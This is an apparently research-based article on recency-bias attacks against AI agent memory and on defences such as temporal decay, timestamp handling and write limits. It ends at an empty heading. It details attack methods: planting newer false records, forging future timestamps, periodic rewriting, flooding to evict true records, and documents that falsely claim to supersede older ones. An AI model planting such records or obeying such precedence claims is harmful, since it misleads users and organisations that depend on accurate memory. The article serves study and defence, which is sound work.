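# Recency-bias attacks on retrieval-augmented memory, and temporal decay and tenant isolation as defences

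## What is retrieval-augmented memory, and why does it favour recent entries?

Retrieval-augmented memory is a store of text records. An AI system fetches the few most relevant records and adds them to its prompt, the text that a language model reads before it answers. A language model on its own carries nothing over from one session to the next, so AI agents (language models connected to tools such as a browser or an email account) use this store to keep a user's preferences, the results of earlier tasks and facts found while doing them.

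Many of these stores rank newer records above older ones. This is sensible because facts change, but it also helps anyone who can add a false record, which will normally be newer than the true one it contradicts. In a recency-bias attack, someone plants a record that is retrieved, or given more weight by the model, because it is or seems newer than the genuine one. Two candidate defences are temporal decay, which lowers a record's score or trust as it ages, and tenant isolation, which confines each user, team or customer to a separate part of the store. Whether either helps depends on fairly small details of how the store works, which are easiest to see by following one record through it.

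### One record, from writing to use

Suppose a customer writes to a firm's support agent, "We have moved, please ship to 40 Harbour Road from now on." A language model first extracts a short statement from the message, such as "The customer's delivery address is 40 Harbour Road". CrewAI's *Memory*, the documentation of a software library for building agents, describes a typical case in which the library extracts three records from a few lines of meeting notes, one each for a planned database migration, its budget and who leads it. The library runs the same extraction on an agent's output after each task.

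An embedding model then turns the statement into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software saves the text and embedding with a timestamp and, in many designs, a source label, such as "user:alice" or "admin" in CrewAI.

Weeks later someone asks the agent where to send a parcel. The software embeds the question in the same way and compares it with the stored embeddings, usually by cosine similarity. For two lists u and v, cosine similarity is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96. The software pastes the k highest-scoring records, the "top k", into the prompt. *MEMSAD* (2026) defines a memory-augmented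 agent as just a language model, a store, an embedding function and a retrieval depth k.

Only the k highest-ranked records normally reach the model, and k is usually small compared with the whole memory. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, set k to 15 for questions whose answers lay somewhere in roughly 250 rounds of conversation, so a record ranked sixteenth would normally have no effect on the answer. Some systems also show the model memories that did not rank in the top k. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, traces one such case in the memory system Letta, which always shows the model certain core blocks of memory. In another case, in Memora, a harmless fact that ranked well brought in a linked episode containing the attacker's text, although the episode itself had not ranked high enough to be retrieved.

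The same machinery also searches document collections such as a company's manuals, where it goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation. What differs is the author. People choose which manuals go into a collection, whereas an agent writes its own memory as it works, from material that strangers partly control. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels through which this happens:

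- an explicit instruction to remember something;
- a standing policy in the agent's system prompt to save whatever seems relevant;
- a summary that the agent writes when its context window fills up or a session ends;
- a reusable procedure that the agent distils from a task it has completed.

An instruction sets the wording only in the first case. In the others, the model selects what to save, and Dash and colleagues observe that its selections are typically not checked before they are stored permanently.

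### The score and its half-life

Cosine similarity contains no time at all. To bring time in, designers add a second term, and the basic form is

score = wₛ · similarity + wᵣ · e^(−λ · age)

The weights wₛ and wᵣ set how much similarity and recency count, and λ (lambda) sets how fast the recency part shrinks. At age zero the exponential equals 1, so a new record gets the full wᵣ. The half-life h, the age at which the exponential has fallen to one half, is usually easier to picture than λ. Solving e^(−λh) = 1/2 gives h = ln 2 / λ, or about 0.693 / λ. A λ of 0.0231 per day means a half-life of 30 days.

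CrewAI also defaults to a half-life of 30 days and writes the same curve as 0.5^(age / half-life). Its score combines similarity (weight 0.5), recency (0.3) and importance (0.2), a number between 0 and 1 that the library fixes when it saves the record. It computes similarity as 1 / (1 + distance) rather than as a raw cosine, which matters when carrying numbers over between systems. Under these defaults, recency contributes 0.30 to the score of a record written today, 0.15 after 30 days, about 0.04 after 90 days and almost nothing after a year. Recency therefore strongly favours a record from this week over one from a few months ago, but barely affects the ranking of records that are two and five years old. The same weights determine a newer record's similarity margin, which is how much less similar it can be than an older record and still rank higher.

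Developers can make the preference for recent entries much stronger. For a team reviewing its last few weeks of work, CrewAI suggests a recency weight of 0.5, a similarity weight of 0.3 and a half-life of seven days, so a newer entry can rank above a more relevant one. For a knowledge base about software architecture, it suggests a recency weight of 0.1 and a half-life of 180 days.

Other current systems also favour recent memories, but they do so in different ways. Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine, describes a memory for coding agents that applies a decay function so that recent memories outrank stale ones. A small library called mememory, described in *Scoring & Recall*, multiplies similarity by decay, where CrewAI adds the two. Multiplying pushes an old record's score towards zero however well it matches the question, while adding preserves the similarity part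 of the score.

### Where the design comes from

The additive score with a recency term comes from *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), which populated a virtual town called Smallville with characters run by a version of ChatGPT. Each character had a "memory stream", a running list of observations such as "The refrigerator is empty". The whole list did not fit into the model's context window and would have distracted the model anyway, so Park and colleagues wrote a function that selected a few records by adding three scores for each one.

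Relevance was the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation. Importance was a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigned when the record was created, such as 2 for cleaning one's room and 8 for asking one's crush out on a date. Recency decayed exponentially, by a factor of 0.995 per game hour, which gives a half-life of ln 0.5 / ln 0.995, or about 138 game hours (a little under six game days).

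Park and colleagues rescaled each of the three scores so that the lowest value in the memory stream became 0 and the highest became 1, then gave all three a weight of 1. Suppose every record in a stream dates from the last 24 game hours. The raw recency values run only from about 0.89 to 1, but rescaling stretches them to run from 0 to 1. The newest record then gets as large an advantage over the oldest as the most relevant record gets over the least relevant, even if the newest and oldest are less than a day apart. Park and colleagues did not test this effect, but it follows from their published formula. The half-life alone is therefore a poor guide to how strongly such a system prefers new entries.

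The recency clock counts the hours since the system last retrieved a record, not since someone wrote it. A record therefore counts as recent for as long as the system keeps retrieving it, and gradually loses priority once retrieval stops. This suits a simulated character in a village, but in a store that an attacker has reached, the same rule would renew a false record each time the system retrieved it.

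Park and colleagues included the recency term so that a character would keep attending to events from a moment ago or from this morning. They were building believable characters, and their reason does not imply that a newer record is more likely to be true. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use their formula, and CrewAI uses recognisably the same three terms.

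### Why a newer record should usually win

The argument for favouring recent entries is different, and rather better, when an assistant stores facts, because facts can change. "The customer's delivery address is 12 Elm Street" and "The customer's delivery address is 40 Harbour Road" are nearly the same sentence and match a question about the address about equally well, so similarity cannot show which address is current. In *It's High Time*, a survey of question answering about time, Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) call the way facts change "knowledge volatility" and therefore consider fixed collections of text inadequate for time-sensitive questions. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) gives the example of computer security, where current attack methods are far more urgent than last year's, and warns that a ranking that ignores time may put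 stale material on top.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) measures how often an outdated document overrides an answer that the model would have got right without it. This happened on 16 of 66 items with GPT-4o and 27 of 77 with a Claude model. A rule that preferred the more recent document reduced both counts to zero. According to the study, these zeros are not a realistic estimate of how well the defence works, because they depend on the up-to-date document having a correct date.

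An attacker can defeat such a rule without forging a date, because a false address added to the store today has an accurate timestamp of today. The recency rule works only as long as the newest record on a subject tends to be the true one, and the attacker can change that by adding a false record. *ER-MIA* (2026), a study of attacks on long-term memory, assumes that the attacker does not know future conversations and so cannot plant a false record before the genuine one exists. The false record is therefore normally the newer of the two, with no extra effort from the attacker.

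Besides the score, a system can favour recent entries through supersession, a rule by which a newer record retires an older one that it contradicts. When CrewAI saves a record whose similarity to an existing one exceeds 0.85, a language model decides whether to keep the old record, merge the two or delete the old one as "outdated, superseded, or contradicted". Unlike a record that only scores low, a deleted record can't be retrieved for a later question. The model can also give a statement more credit because its text includes a date or a word such as "now" or "moved". *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tests the effect of dates by adding artificial publication dates to otherwise unchanged passages and measuring how far a language model's ranking shifts. This effect can occur even in a system whose score has no recency term.

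### The attacker

Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into a memory so that later sessions retrieve it. In prompt injection, which is better known, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the model is currently reading. Dash and colleagues point out that prompt injection requires the attacker's text to be present every time, while poisoning needs only one successful write. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that the assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. *MemoryDojo* records a similar case in Letta, where an instruction from an email in the first session was still at the top of the memory that the agent received before its twentieth session.

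A recency-bias attacker can write to memory through ordinary channels, such as a web page the agent visits, an email it reads, a shared document or a user account, but cannot edit or delete existing records or change how records are ranked. Karunanidhi assumes roughly this, and adds that the attacker can guess what users will ask and word the false record to match. In one of his examples, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, and the false record is a short, friendly exchange in which the assistant gives the number as 15. Nothing in the exchange looks like an attack, and a four-stage filter that screened every write rejected none of the 360 false records of this sort. They therefore have to be dealt with at the ranking stage.

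Published threat models differ in some of their assumptions, which limits how far results from one apply to another. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who act as users and stores that several users share. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker is an ordinary user of a shared memory. The attacker asks about one patient and mentions in passing that this patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent stores its resulting reasoning and retrieves it when a later user asks a question. Stronger assumptions are also common. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) notes that in two much-cited attacks, AgentPoison and PoisonedRAG, the adversary inserts records directly. Such work shows what a bad record can do once it is in the store, but leaves open how it would get there.

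"Recency-bias attack" describes several published techniques but is not an established term. Dash and colleagues sort memory poisoning into six classes, none named after recency. The closest is probably policy-conformant fact injection, which uses a fabricated fact that fits the agent's own rule for what to save. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* uses "recency bias" to mean a weakness of the models, which it calls under-explored. Anyone searching the literature for the phrase will find little, and has to look instead for attacks that succeed partly because of an entry's age.

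### How researchers measure success

The injection success rate is the share of attempts that end with the attacker's record in the store. The attack success rate is the share of test queries on which the system does or says what the attacker wanted. A high injection rate alone is weak evidence of harm, because the attack success rate can be much lower. Dong and colleagues report averages of 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. The gap was far wider in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), where an agent that retrieved only three memories accepted about 99% of the poisoned records but almost never acted on them. Attack success rose when the agent retrieved ten.

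Papers also use different labels for their measurements. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the target content is in the store, so their average "attack success rate" of 50.46% is closer to what others call injection success. They report later influence separately, at 41.05%. *MIND* (2026) measures how often the system retrieves the poisoned content, how often that content then sways the agent, and how often the final answer is wrong, counting "I don't know" as wrong. Separating these stages helps in studying recency, because a recency term in the retrieval score affects the first stage, while dates and words that the model reads affect the second. A single end-to-end figure combines both effects.

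Utility retained is the share of a memory's unattacked accuracy that survives an attack. It captures a failure that attack success can miss, in which false records crowd out the true one and the system gives neither the right answer nor the attacker's. Karunanidhi measured it on LongMemEval, a standard test of long-term memory. With three false records per question, making up 1.2% of the store, accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, so the memory retained 35% of its utility. A false record ranked first for every question because the false records echoed the questions' wording. False records made up 20% of what the model read, or three records out of fifteen, so on these figures all three were retrieved each time. None of Karunanidhi's test configurations isolates the decay term, so the result does not show how much more effective the attack would have been if the false records had also been newer.

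## How does a recency term let a new false entry displace an old true one?

Karunanidhi's false records ranked first on wording alone, because the memory under attack used plain semantic search with no reranking. A recency term makes wording less important, so a false record that matches the question poorly can outrank a true one that matches it well if the true one is old enough.

The scoring formula determines how poorly a new false entry can match the query and still outrank an old true one. No published experiment appears to vary the recency weight while an attacker writes to the memory, so the margins here are derived from the formulas rather than measured.

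### The similarity margin

Let s stand for a record's similarity to the question and r for its recency value, which is 1 for a new record and halves with every half-life. Under the additive score, the false record ranks above the true one when

wₛ · s(false) + wᵣ · r(false) > wₛ · s(true) + wᵣ · r(true)

Moving the similarities to one side and dividing by wₛ gives

s(true) − s(false) < (wᵣ / wₛ) · (r(false) − r(true))

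The left side is the similarity deficit, which is how much less closely the false record matches the question than the true one does. The right side is the similarity margin. The false record outranks the true one whenever the deficit is smaller than the margin.

Suppose a company's finance system stored a note 90 days ago that employees may claim up to €500 without approval. Yesterday an attacker added a false note to the same memory with a limit of €5,000. The memory weights similarity at 0.7 and recency at 0.3, and recency has a half-life of 30 days. Ninety days is three half-lives, so the true note has a recency value of 0.125, while the day-old false note has 0.977. The false note therefore ranks higher unless the true note's similarity score exceeds the false note's by a margin of at least (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.977 − 0.125), or about 0.365.

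An employee now asks how much she can claim. The true note has a similarity of 0.86. The false note is part of a sentence mostly about something else, so its similarity is only 0.50. The false note scores 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.977 = 0.643, while the true note scores 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.640. The false note narrowly ranks higher, though it would have been far behind without the recency term.

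The table shows how changing one setting affects the margin while the rest of the example stays the same. The two weights always add up to 1.

| Setting changed | Value | Similarity margin |
|---|---|---|
| Recency weight | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Recency weight | 0.3 (the example) | 0.365 |
| Recency weight | 0.5 | 0.852 |
| Half-life | 7 days | 0.388 |
| Half-life | 14 days | 0.403 |
| Half-life | 90 days | 0.211 |
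| Half-life | 180 days | 0.124 |
| Age of the true note | 7 days | 0.054 |
| Age of the true note | 30 days | 0.204 |
| Age of the true note | 365 days | 0.419 |

The recency weight matters most, because the margin can never exceed wᵣ / wₛ, which is 0.43 in the example. The true note's age matters a lot for the first few months but hardly at all after that, because its recency value has already fallen to 0.125 and can't drop much further. Shortening the half-life widens the margin only down to about 14 days. Below that, the margin narrows because the false note's own recency value drops noticeably in its first day.

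Actual systems weight recency very differently, which changes how large a similarity deficit a newer record can overcome. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of working memory in coding agents, adapts the three-part score of *Generative Agents* with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3.0 for relevance and 2.0 for importance. With these weights, recency can make up for at most a sixth of the similarity range among the candidates. *AURA* (2026), an agent design meant to anticipate what users need, sets recency and similarity both to 0.3, so a fresh enough record can make up for almost any deficit. CrewAI's defaults would put the margin in the expense example at about 0.51. Its suggested settings for a team reviewing recent weeks would put the margin at about 1.5, more than the whole range of its similarity score, so any day-old record would outrank any 90-day-old one of equal importance.

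Systems that score importance add a separate term for it. If the false note has a higher importance value than the true one, the margin grows by the difference, multiplied by the importance weight and divided by wₛ.

### When the system multiplies

Some systems multiply similarity by recency instead of adding the two. *FRESCO* (2026), a benchmark for ranking documents whose facts change, describes published rankers of both kinds. The condition for the false record to win becomes a ratio:

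s(false) / s(true) > r(true) / r(false)

In the expense example, the right side is 0.125 / 0.977, or about 0.13. The false note therefore needs only 13% of the true note's similarity, which is 0.11 against 0.86. With these ages and a 30-day half-life, multiplying the scores makes the attack much easier than adding them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Under exponential decay, the ratio depends only on the gap between the two ages, here 89 days, and no weight limits it. Each additional half-life in the gap halves the similarity the false record needs.

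*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) shows why a designer would still want a recency term. In its worked example, a clinician asks about a patient's current status, and the old and new cancer treatments both have a similarity of 0.8, so only age can separate them. Multiplying the newer treatment's similarity by its freshness of 0.90 gives it a score of 0.722. The method also gives facts different shelf lives, which is 98 days for this treatment. A long shelf life could help with an expense limit, which a company may not change for years, because it would bring the ratio back towards 1. However, it would also keep a superseded limit near the top of the ranking for longer.

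### Outranking is not yet displacing

If the system retrieves fifteen records, the prompt will usually include both expense notes, whichever ranks higher. When it retrieves k records, the true note is left out only if k others score above it. One false note is enough when k is 1, but when k is 5 and no other records outrank the true note, the attacker needs five false notes, each within the margin.

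It is not hard for an attacker to write several false notes. *SMSR* (2026) tests a defence for persistent agent memory against an attacker whose writes pass authentication. With the full defence on, flooding the memory succeeded in 43.1% of trials with one entry and 96.2% with three. The experiment varied the number of entries and not their age, so it does not test recency directly, but it suggests that a margin wide enough for one false note becomes more dangerous when the attacker can write three.

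Retrieving more memories (a larger k) may help keep the true note in view, but it also lets in more of the attacker's records. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), where the poison arrives through tool results, end-to-end attack success rose from 34–39% with one retrieved memory to 67–73% with five, and rose little with more than five. *ER-MIA* also found that the memory system Mem0 did worse under attack with a larger k.

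### What experiments show about the recency weight

*Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* comes closest to a direct test, though it involves no attacker. Grofsky ranked 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities using the additive score with a 14-day half-life, and varied the recency weight. For a query about SQL injection, the newest relevant description ranked 50th by similarity alone, 6th with a recency weight of 0.3, and 3rd with a weight of 0.7. A false record would get the same boost, because the formula does not take truth into account.

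The recency term raised the newest description of a privilege-escalation flaw from 2,173rd by similarity to only 314th and 104th. The margin compares two records at a time, and outranking old records doesn't help much when many others are also recent. The corpus covers about eight months, at roughly 18 descriptions a day, so the newest had about 250 competitors from the previous two weeks. A false note in a busy memory faces the same competition. It gains most in a memory with few recent entries, or on a subject that can go months without a new one, such as an expense limit.

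Similarity also varied fairly little among documents on the same topic, with a standard deviation between 0.06 and 0.10. The study's default settings would give a margin of 0.40 in the expense example, so a gap of 90 days would usually outweigh any difference in wording among records on the same topic. In a set of artificial logs with nearly identical texts, a recency weight of just 0.05 put the newest relevant record in the top ten for every query. Lowering the recency weight therefore helps much more against a clumsy false note than against a close copy of the true one with the number changed, because the close copy hardly depends on the recency term.

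Many systems first shortlist records by similarity and apply recency only to the shortlist. In the vulnerability corpus, the newest relevant document made a shortlist of 50 for one query in five. Grofsky treats this low rate as a defect, and it is one for freshness, but the same cutoff would keep out a false record that depends on its date to rank highly. The cutoff offers less protection in an agent's memory of a few hundred records, where 50 is a large share of the store.

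Lowering the recency weight may reduce accuracy on updated facts less than one would expect. Karunanidhi tested a memory with no recency term, and before any attack it answered 93.6% of the benchmark's 78 knowledge-update questions correctly. The prompt held fifteen records, so the model could presumably see the old and new versions of a fact together and choose between them. In Grofsky's corpus, the share of on-topic documents in the top ten fell from 0.84 with no recency term to 0.76 and then 0.68 as the weight rose.

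Studies that do include an attacker vary factors other than age. *MemPoison* (2026) changes k in its retrieval tests and holds the rest of the memory fixed. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) comes closer. Its poisoning experiment switches off the score that decides which memories to keep, but it also switches off the prioritising of branches, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of age. *InjecMEM* (2026) calls the combination of continuous writing and mixed retrieval methods an "underexplored attack surface", which still seems fair. It also points out that later changes to the memory can weaken the planted record. Ordinary new entries have the recency advantage too.

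### Writing the false note again

The easiest way for an attacker to keep a false note recent is to write it again, because each new copy starts at age zero. Under the example's settings, a false note with a similarity of 0.60, which is 0.26 below the true note's 0.86, keeps its lead for about 16 days. A new copy every two weeks would keep it ahead indefinitely.

The attacker may not have to write the false entry directly. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) studies a non-malicious version of the problem, in which an agent rereads an outdated source and the old fact returns as if it were new. A false statement on a page that an agent visits every week would return in the same way. One of the memory systems in the study has a guard against reviving facts it has already retired, which would also stop a false entry from returning after someone had corrected it. However, if a fact does revert, for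 example because a company restores last year's limit, the guard wrongly treats the true update as a stale repeat.

Write limits are the more general countermeasure. DataRobot's *agentic memory*, the documentation of a commercial memory service, describes a monthly quota on requests and a cap on storage. A quota restrains an attacker who needs hundreds of writes, but this attack needs only about two a month, and any limit that low would stop the memory from working for everyone else. Recognising a repeat and keeping the date of the first copy would be better, although the system would then also ignore a real confirmation that an old fact still holds.

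Newer entries can also displace corrections that defenders add. *EvolvAttack* (2026) planted a backdoor in the model behind a computer-using agent and tested adding clean entries to the agent's memory as a remedy. Later interactions quickly displaced a single batch of clean entries, and attack success returned to 100%. A continuous supply of clean entries held it to about 50%. The compromised model kept producing bad entries itself, so these figures don't carry over to an attacker who can only write to memory, but they do show how quickly newer entries can displace a one-off correction.

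### Being retrieved

LangChain's *Time-weighted integration* documents a retriever that, like the one in *Generative Agents*, measures a record's age from the last time the system retrieved it. The default decay in the Python version is 0.01 per hour, according to LangChain's *decay_rate*, giving a half-life of about 69 hours. The retriever weights similarity and recency equally. In the expense example, the margin would be about 0.79, provided the system had not retrieved the true note in the 90 days.

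If employees ask about the limit every day and the system retrieves the true note each time, that note's last retrieval is never more than a day old, so a day-old false note has no recency margin over it. If they ask only once a week, the true note's recency value falls to about 0.18 before the next question, and the margin can reach about 0.60. Refresh on access therefore protects frequently used facts but leaves those that people rarely ask about exposed. It also favours whichever note first outranks the other.

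Suppose that, in the original example, a note's age resets to zero whenever it is retrieved, k is 1, and the false note has a similarity of 0.60. The first question retrieves the false note and resets its age, while the true note keeps ageing. With one question a week, the false note's recency value never falls below 0.85. Employees who ask about the limit therefore keep the false answer in place, and the attacker does not need to act again.

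Counting age from creation breaks this loop, and the false note would lose its lead after about 16 days. However, it makes old facts in constant use more vulnerable. A three-month-old expense limit that somebody looks up every day would again count as 90 days old, and the next false note would have the full margin of 0.365 over it. The safer way to count age therefore depends on how often people look up the fact under attack.

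Some designs compromise between the two. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025), which designs conversational agents modelled on a particular person, scores the time since creation and the time since last access separately, then combines the scores. *Measure Before You Manage* restarts the clock for records that its memory admits, but not for those that the software includes in the prompt automatically. A false note's clock would therefore still restart if the memory admitted it. Neither design seems to have been tested against an attacker.

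### Supplying one's own date

Several memory services let the client say when a memory was created. Mem0 uses this timestamp "instead of the current time". TinyHumans' *Timestamps* describes a decay model that directly uses the client's creation date.

An attacker gains almost nothing by claiming that the false note is new, because it already is. Changing its age from one day to zero widens the margin by about 0.01. A future date has a much larger effect because it makes the age negative. At an age of minus 30 days, the formula 0.5^(age / half-life) gives a recency value of 2, and the margin rises from 0.365 to about 0.80. At minus 90 days, the value is 8, and the false note outranks every record in the store. Treating negative ages as zero prevents this jump, but the note keeps a recency value of 1 until its claimed date arrives.

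Grofsky's code measures age from the most recent timestamp in the corpus, not from the actual date, so that repeated runs give identical results. This is sensible for an evaluation, but in a live memory, one false record dated a year ahead would make every other record appear a year older. With a 14-day half-life, their recency values would all drop to practically zero, even those of genuine notes written that morning, giving the false record the maximum recency advantage over all of them.

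An outsider who sends an email can't normally set a field in the memory's API. The risk arises when the application fills that field from something the outsider controls, such as the date in an email header or a document's metadata.

The server can counter this attack directly by stamping each record on arrival and ignoring the client's date when it computes recency. Customers have good reasons to dislike this. Mem0 lists importing old data and keeping events in order among the benefits of custom timestamps. Zep, another memory service, used to date facts by arrival time. Its *Backfilled conversations are dated at the timestamp you provide* explains that imported history then came back with the wrong dates. A company that loads five years of old records into a server-stamped memory makes all of them look new, including outdated expense limits.

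Keeping two dates for each entry avoids most of the conflict. *LEDGER* (2026), a design for auditable agent memory, distinguishes valid time, the period in which a fact was true, from recording time, when the memory stored it. The recency term could use the server's recording time, and questions about the past could use valid time. *LEDGER* uses a simplified setting in which the two coincide, and bulk imports would still need separate treatment. In their conference talk *Trust No History*, Kaharova and Komenda recommend signing each entry's metadata, including the timestamp. A signature shows that nobody has changed the date since signing, but not that the date was correct when it was signed.

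### Filling the store

When a fixed-size memory is full, it has to drop something, and many drop the oldest records. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes a common design, a sliding window that appends a summary of each new session and cuts off the oldest text at a set limit. An attacker can use this rule to remove a true record without permission to delete.

Say the finance memory can hold 1,000 records and normally gains ten a day. After 90 days, about 900 records are newer than the true note, so roughly another 100 writes push it out. Once the true note is gone, the false note no longer needs a particular similarity or date to beat it, and a larger k can't bring the true note back. But flooding is much easier to notice than adding one note, and it also removes every other record of about the same age.

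Write limits work better here than against occasional rewriting, because the attacker has to write many records. A service can also refuse new records when its store is full. That keeps the old records, including the true note, but an attacker who fills the store can then prevent the finance team from recording a new limit.

Protecting individual records is the more precise remedy. *Memory Management and Contextual Consistency for Long-Running Low-Code Agents* (2025) ranks memories for removal by a score that combines recency, relevance and a value set by a person, who can mark a record "retain permanently". The drawback is that someone has to choose which records to protect, and has to remember to remove protection from the expense limit when the company changes it. Otherwise the system will keep the outdated limit.

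Letting the model decide which entries are important enough to protect takes less effort but is less safe, because the model may protect the attacker's entry. A different paper also called *MemPoison* (2026) found that its poisoned records remained effective after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, even as the memory merged, updated and forgot entries. According to the paper, they escaped being forgotten partly because their wording made them seem important.

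## How do attackers use a preference for newer claims?

A memory can favour new claims even if its retrieval score has no recency term. Many systems use a language model to reorder search results, and the model that writes the answer has to choose between records that disagree. In memories with supersession, a new fact can also replace an old one. An attacker can exploit a preference for newer claims at any of these points, but supersession is the most dangerous because it can remove the true record from the search.

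### Dates and rerankers

A reranker puts the first hundred or so search results in a better order. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* tests whether a date alone changes that order. The researchers took 129 web-search queries, retrieved 100 passages for each by keyword matching, and had a language model rank them by relevance. They then added an artificial publication date to the start of every passage and repeated the ranking. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, the one above it got 1 January 2024, and so on up to the first passage, which got 1926. The order would stay roughly the same if the model ignored the dates and would reverse if it ranked by date alone.

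With all seven models, the average date of the top ten passages moved forward, by between 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B) and 4.8 years (LLaMA3-8B). Neighbouring passages were dated a year apart, so replacing one top-ten passage with one from the middle of the list would shift the average by about 4.8 years. The average passage moved about two places with GPT-4o and five with LLaMA3-8B. The largest single move was 95 places, with GPT-3.5-turbo.

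In a second test, the researchers showed four of the models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant, and asked which passage in each pair was more relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. LLaMA3-8B switched to the newer-dated passage in 25% of pairs, LLaMA3-70B in 21%, Qwen2.5-7B in 12% and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%. The larger model in each family switched less often overall, but on passages rated highly relevant, LLaMA3-70B switched in 30% of pairs and LLaMA3-8B in 24%.

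These figures probably overstate the effect of dates. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would make it newer on average. Every switch in the pairwise test counted as a switch towards the newer passage, even if the model would have switched after any change to the text. The study describes no run in which all passages got the same date, which would have shown how much of the movement was noise. However, the passages in places 11 to 20 also became newer with every model, which the design does not guarantee, so there is some evidence of a real preference.

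The study tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and two sizes each of LLaMA 3 and Qwen2.5, all from 2023 and 2024, so it can't show how strong the preference is in current models. It also used very large date gaps, 45 years in the pairwise test, while two notes about an expense limit may be three months apart. But the preference could be stronger between two contradictory expense limits than between two passages that merely cover the same topic, because there is good reason to prefer the newer limit.

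Telling a reranker to prefer recent records seems unreliable. *When Old Facts Return* tests this on 130 facts derived from software fixes, each with an old value and a new one. The author stored all the old values, then all the new ones, and asked for the current value. The system gave the old value for 37.7% of questions with an ordinary reranker and 41.5% with one told to favour recent records, while accuracy stayed at 59.2%. The experiment used small local models, so a stronger model might follow the instruction better. Still, an attacker can't assume that a model will pick a record just because it is the newest, which is a reason to claim in the text itself that the record is new.

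### Text that presents itself as a correction

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, gave an early demonstration in a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's documents. They invented a company and planted a false sales report alongside the true one. When the false report contained only false figures, Copilot presented both reports with links, so a reader could see the conflict. After they added a sentence saying that the false report took precedence over all other documents, Copilot mentioned only that report.

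RoyChowdhury and colleagues list three sentences an attacker can use. One asserts that the document has priority, another that it is correct, and another that it is the most recent. All three also instruct the model not to use other documents, so the test can't show whether the claim of newness has any effect by itself. The paper reports that Copilot's answer took 74 to 406 seconds to change, depending on the number of documents, but it gives no success rates.

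*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one document per question. The document makes a claim but gives the model no instruction. It begins with the question itself so that the search will find it, then says that the correct answer is outdated and that recent data supports the attacker's answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites this as ordinary prose.

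Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptRAG on 100 questions from each of three standard question sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The system retrieved five texts per question from collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84–98% of questions. A single document from the older attack PoisonedRAG, which supports the false answer without calling the true one outdated, succeeded on 52–83%.

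A false claim of an update can mislead a model even when the fact could not have changed. For example, GPT-4o-mini under attack answered that Brazil, rather than Uruguay, hosted and won the first World Cup.

CorruptRAG also usually succeeded when Zhang and colleagues added five texts with the correct answer for each question and retrieved ten texts instead of five. It succeeded on 72–81% of questions, while PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69–83% to 1–17%. A likely reason is that the planted document describes older sources as wrong, so the model can dismiss the added texts as outdated too. Retrieving more memories may therefore help less against a false correction than against a bare false statement.

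Filters that look for instructions do not help much either, because a false statement about what is current contains no instruction. A language model that screened the retrieved texts for explicit instructions caught 83–96% of ordinary prompt injections but at most 10% of CorruptRAG's documents, and it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the harmless texts.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the bare claim of newness with a false account of why the answer changed. The planted document describes the old answer as formerly standard, recounts made-up events that overturned it, and lists several institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. The attacker's language model then checks whether the document alone produces the false answer, and revises it up to twice if it doesn't. In the paper's example, the document cites supposedly newly catalogued studio contracts as evidence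 that a film's old cast lists credited the wrong actor.

Lu and colleagues compared five kinds of planted document on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One kind, AuthChain, uses a chain of made-up evidence and an appeal to authority. The table gives the range of attack success across the four models when each question had one planted document.

| Planted document | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
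|---|---|---|---|
| False answer only (PoisonedRAG) | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| Old answer called outdated (CorruptRAG) | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| The same, rewritten as prose | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| Evidence and authority (AuthChain) | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| Invented change and authorities (ToxicRAG) | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

CorruptRAG did much worse here than in its own paper, which used different models and a different search setup. The collections were also far smaller. Natural Questions had only 115–127 genuine passages, and at least one planted document appeared in the results for every question, so its figures mostly reflect how the model chose between conflicting texts. The figures come from single runs, and the questions may have differed between attacks, so small differences in the table mean little.

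### Is it newness or authority that persuades the model?

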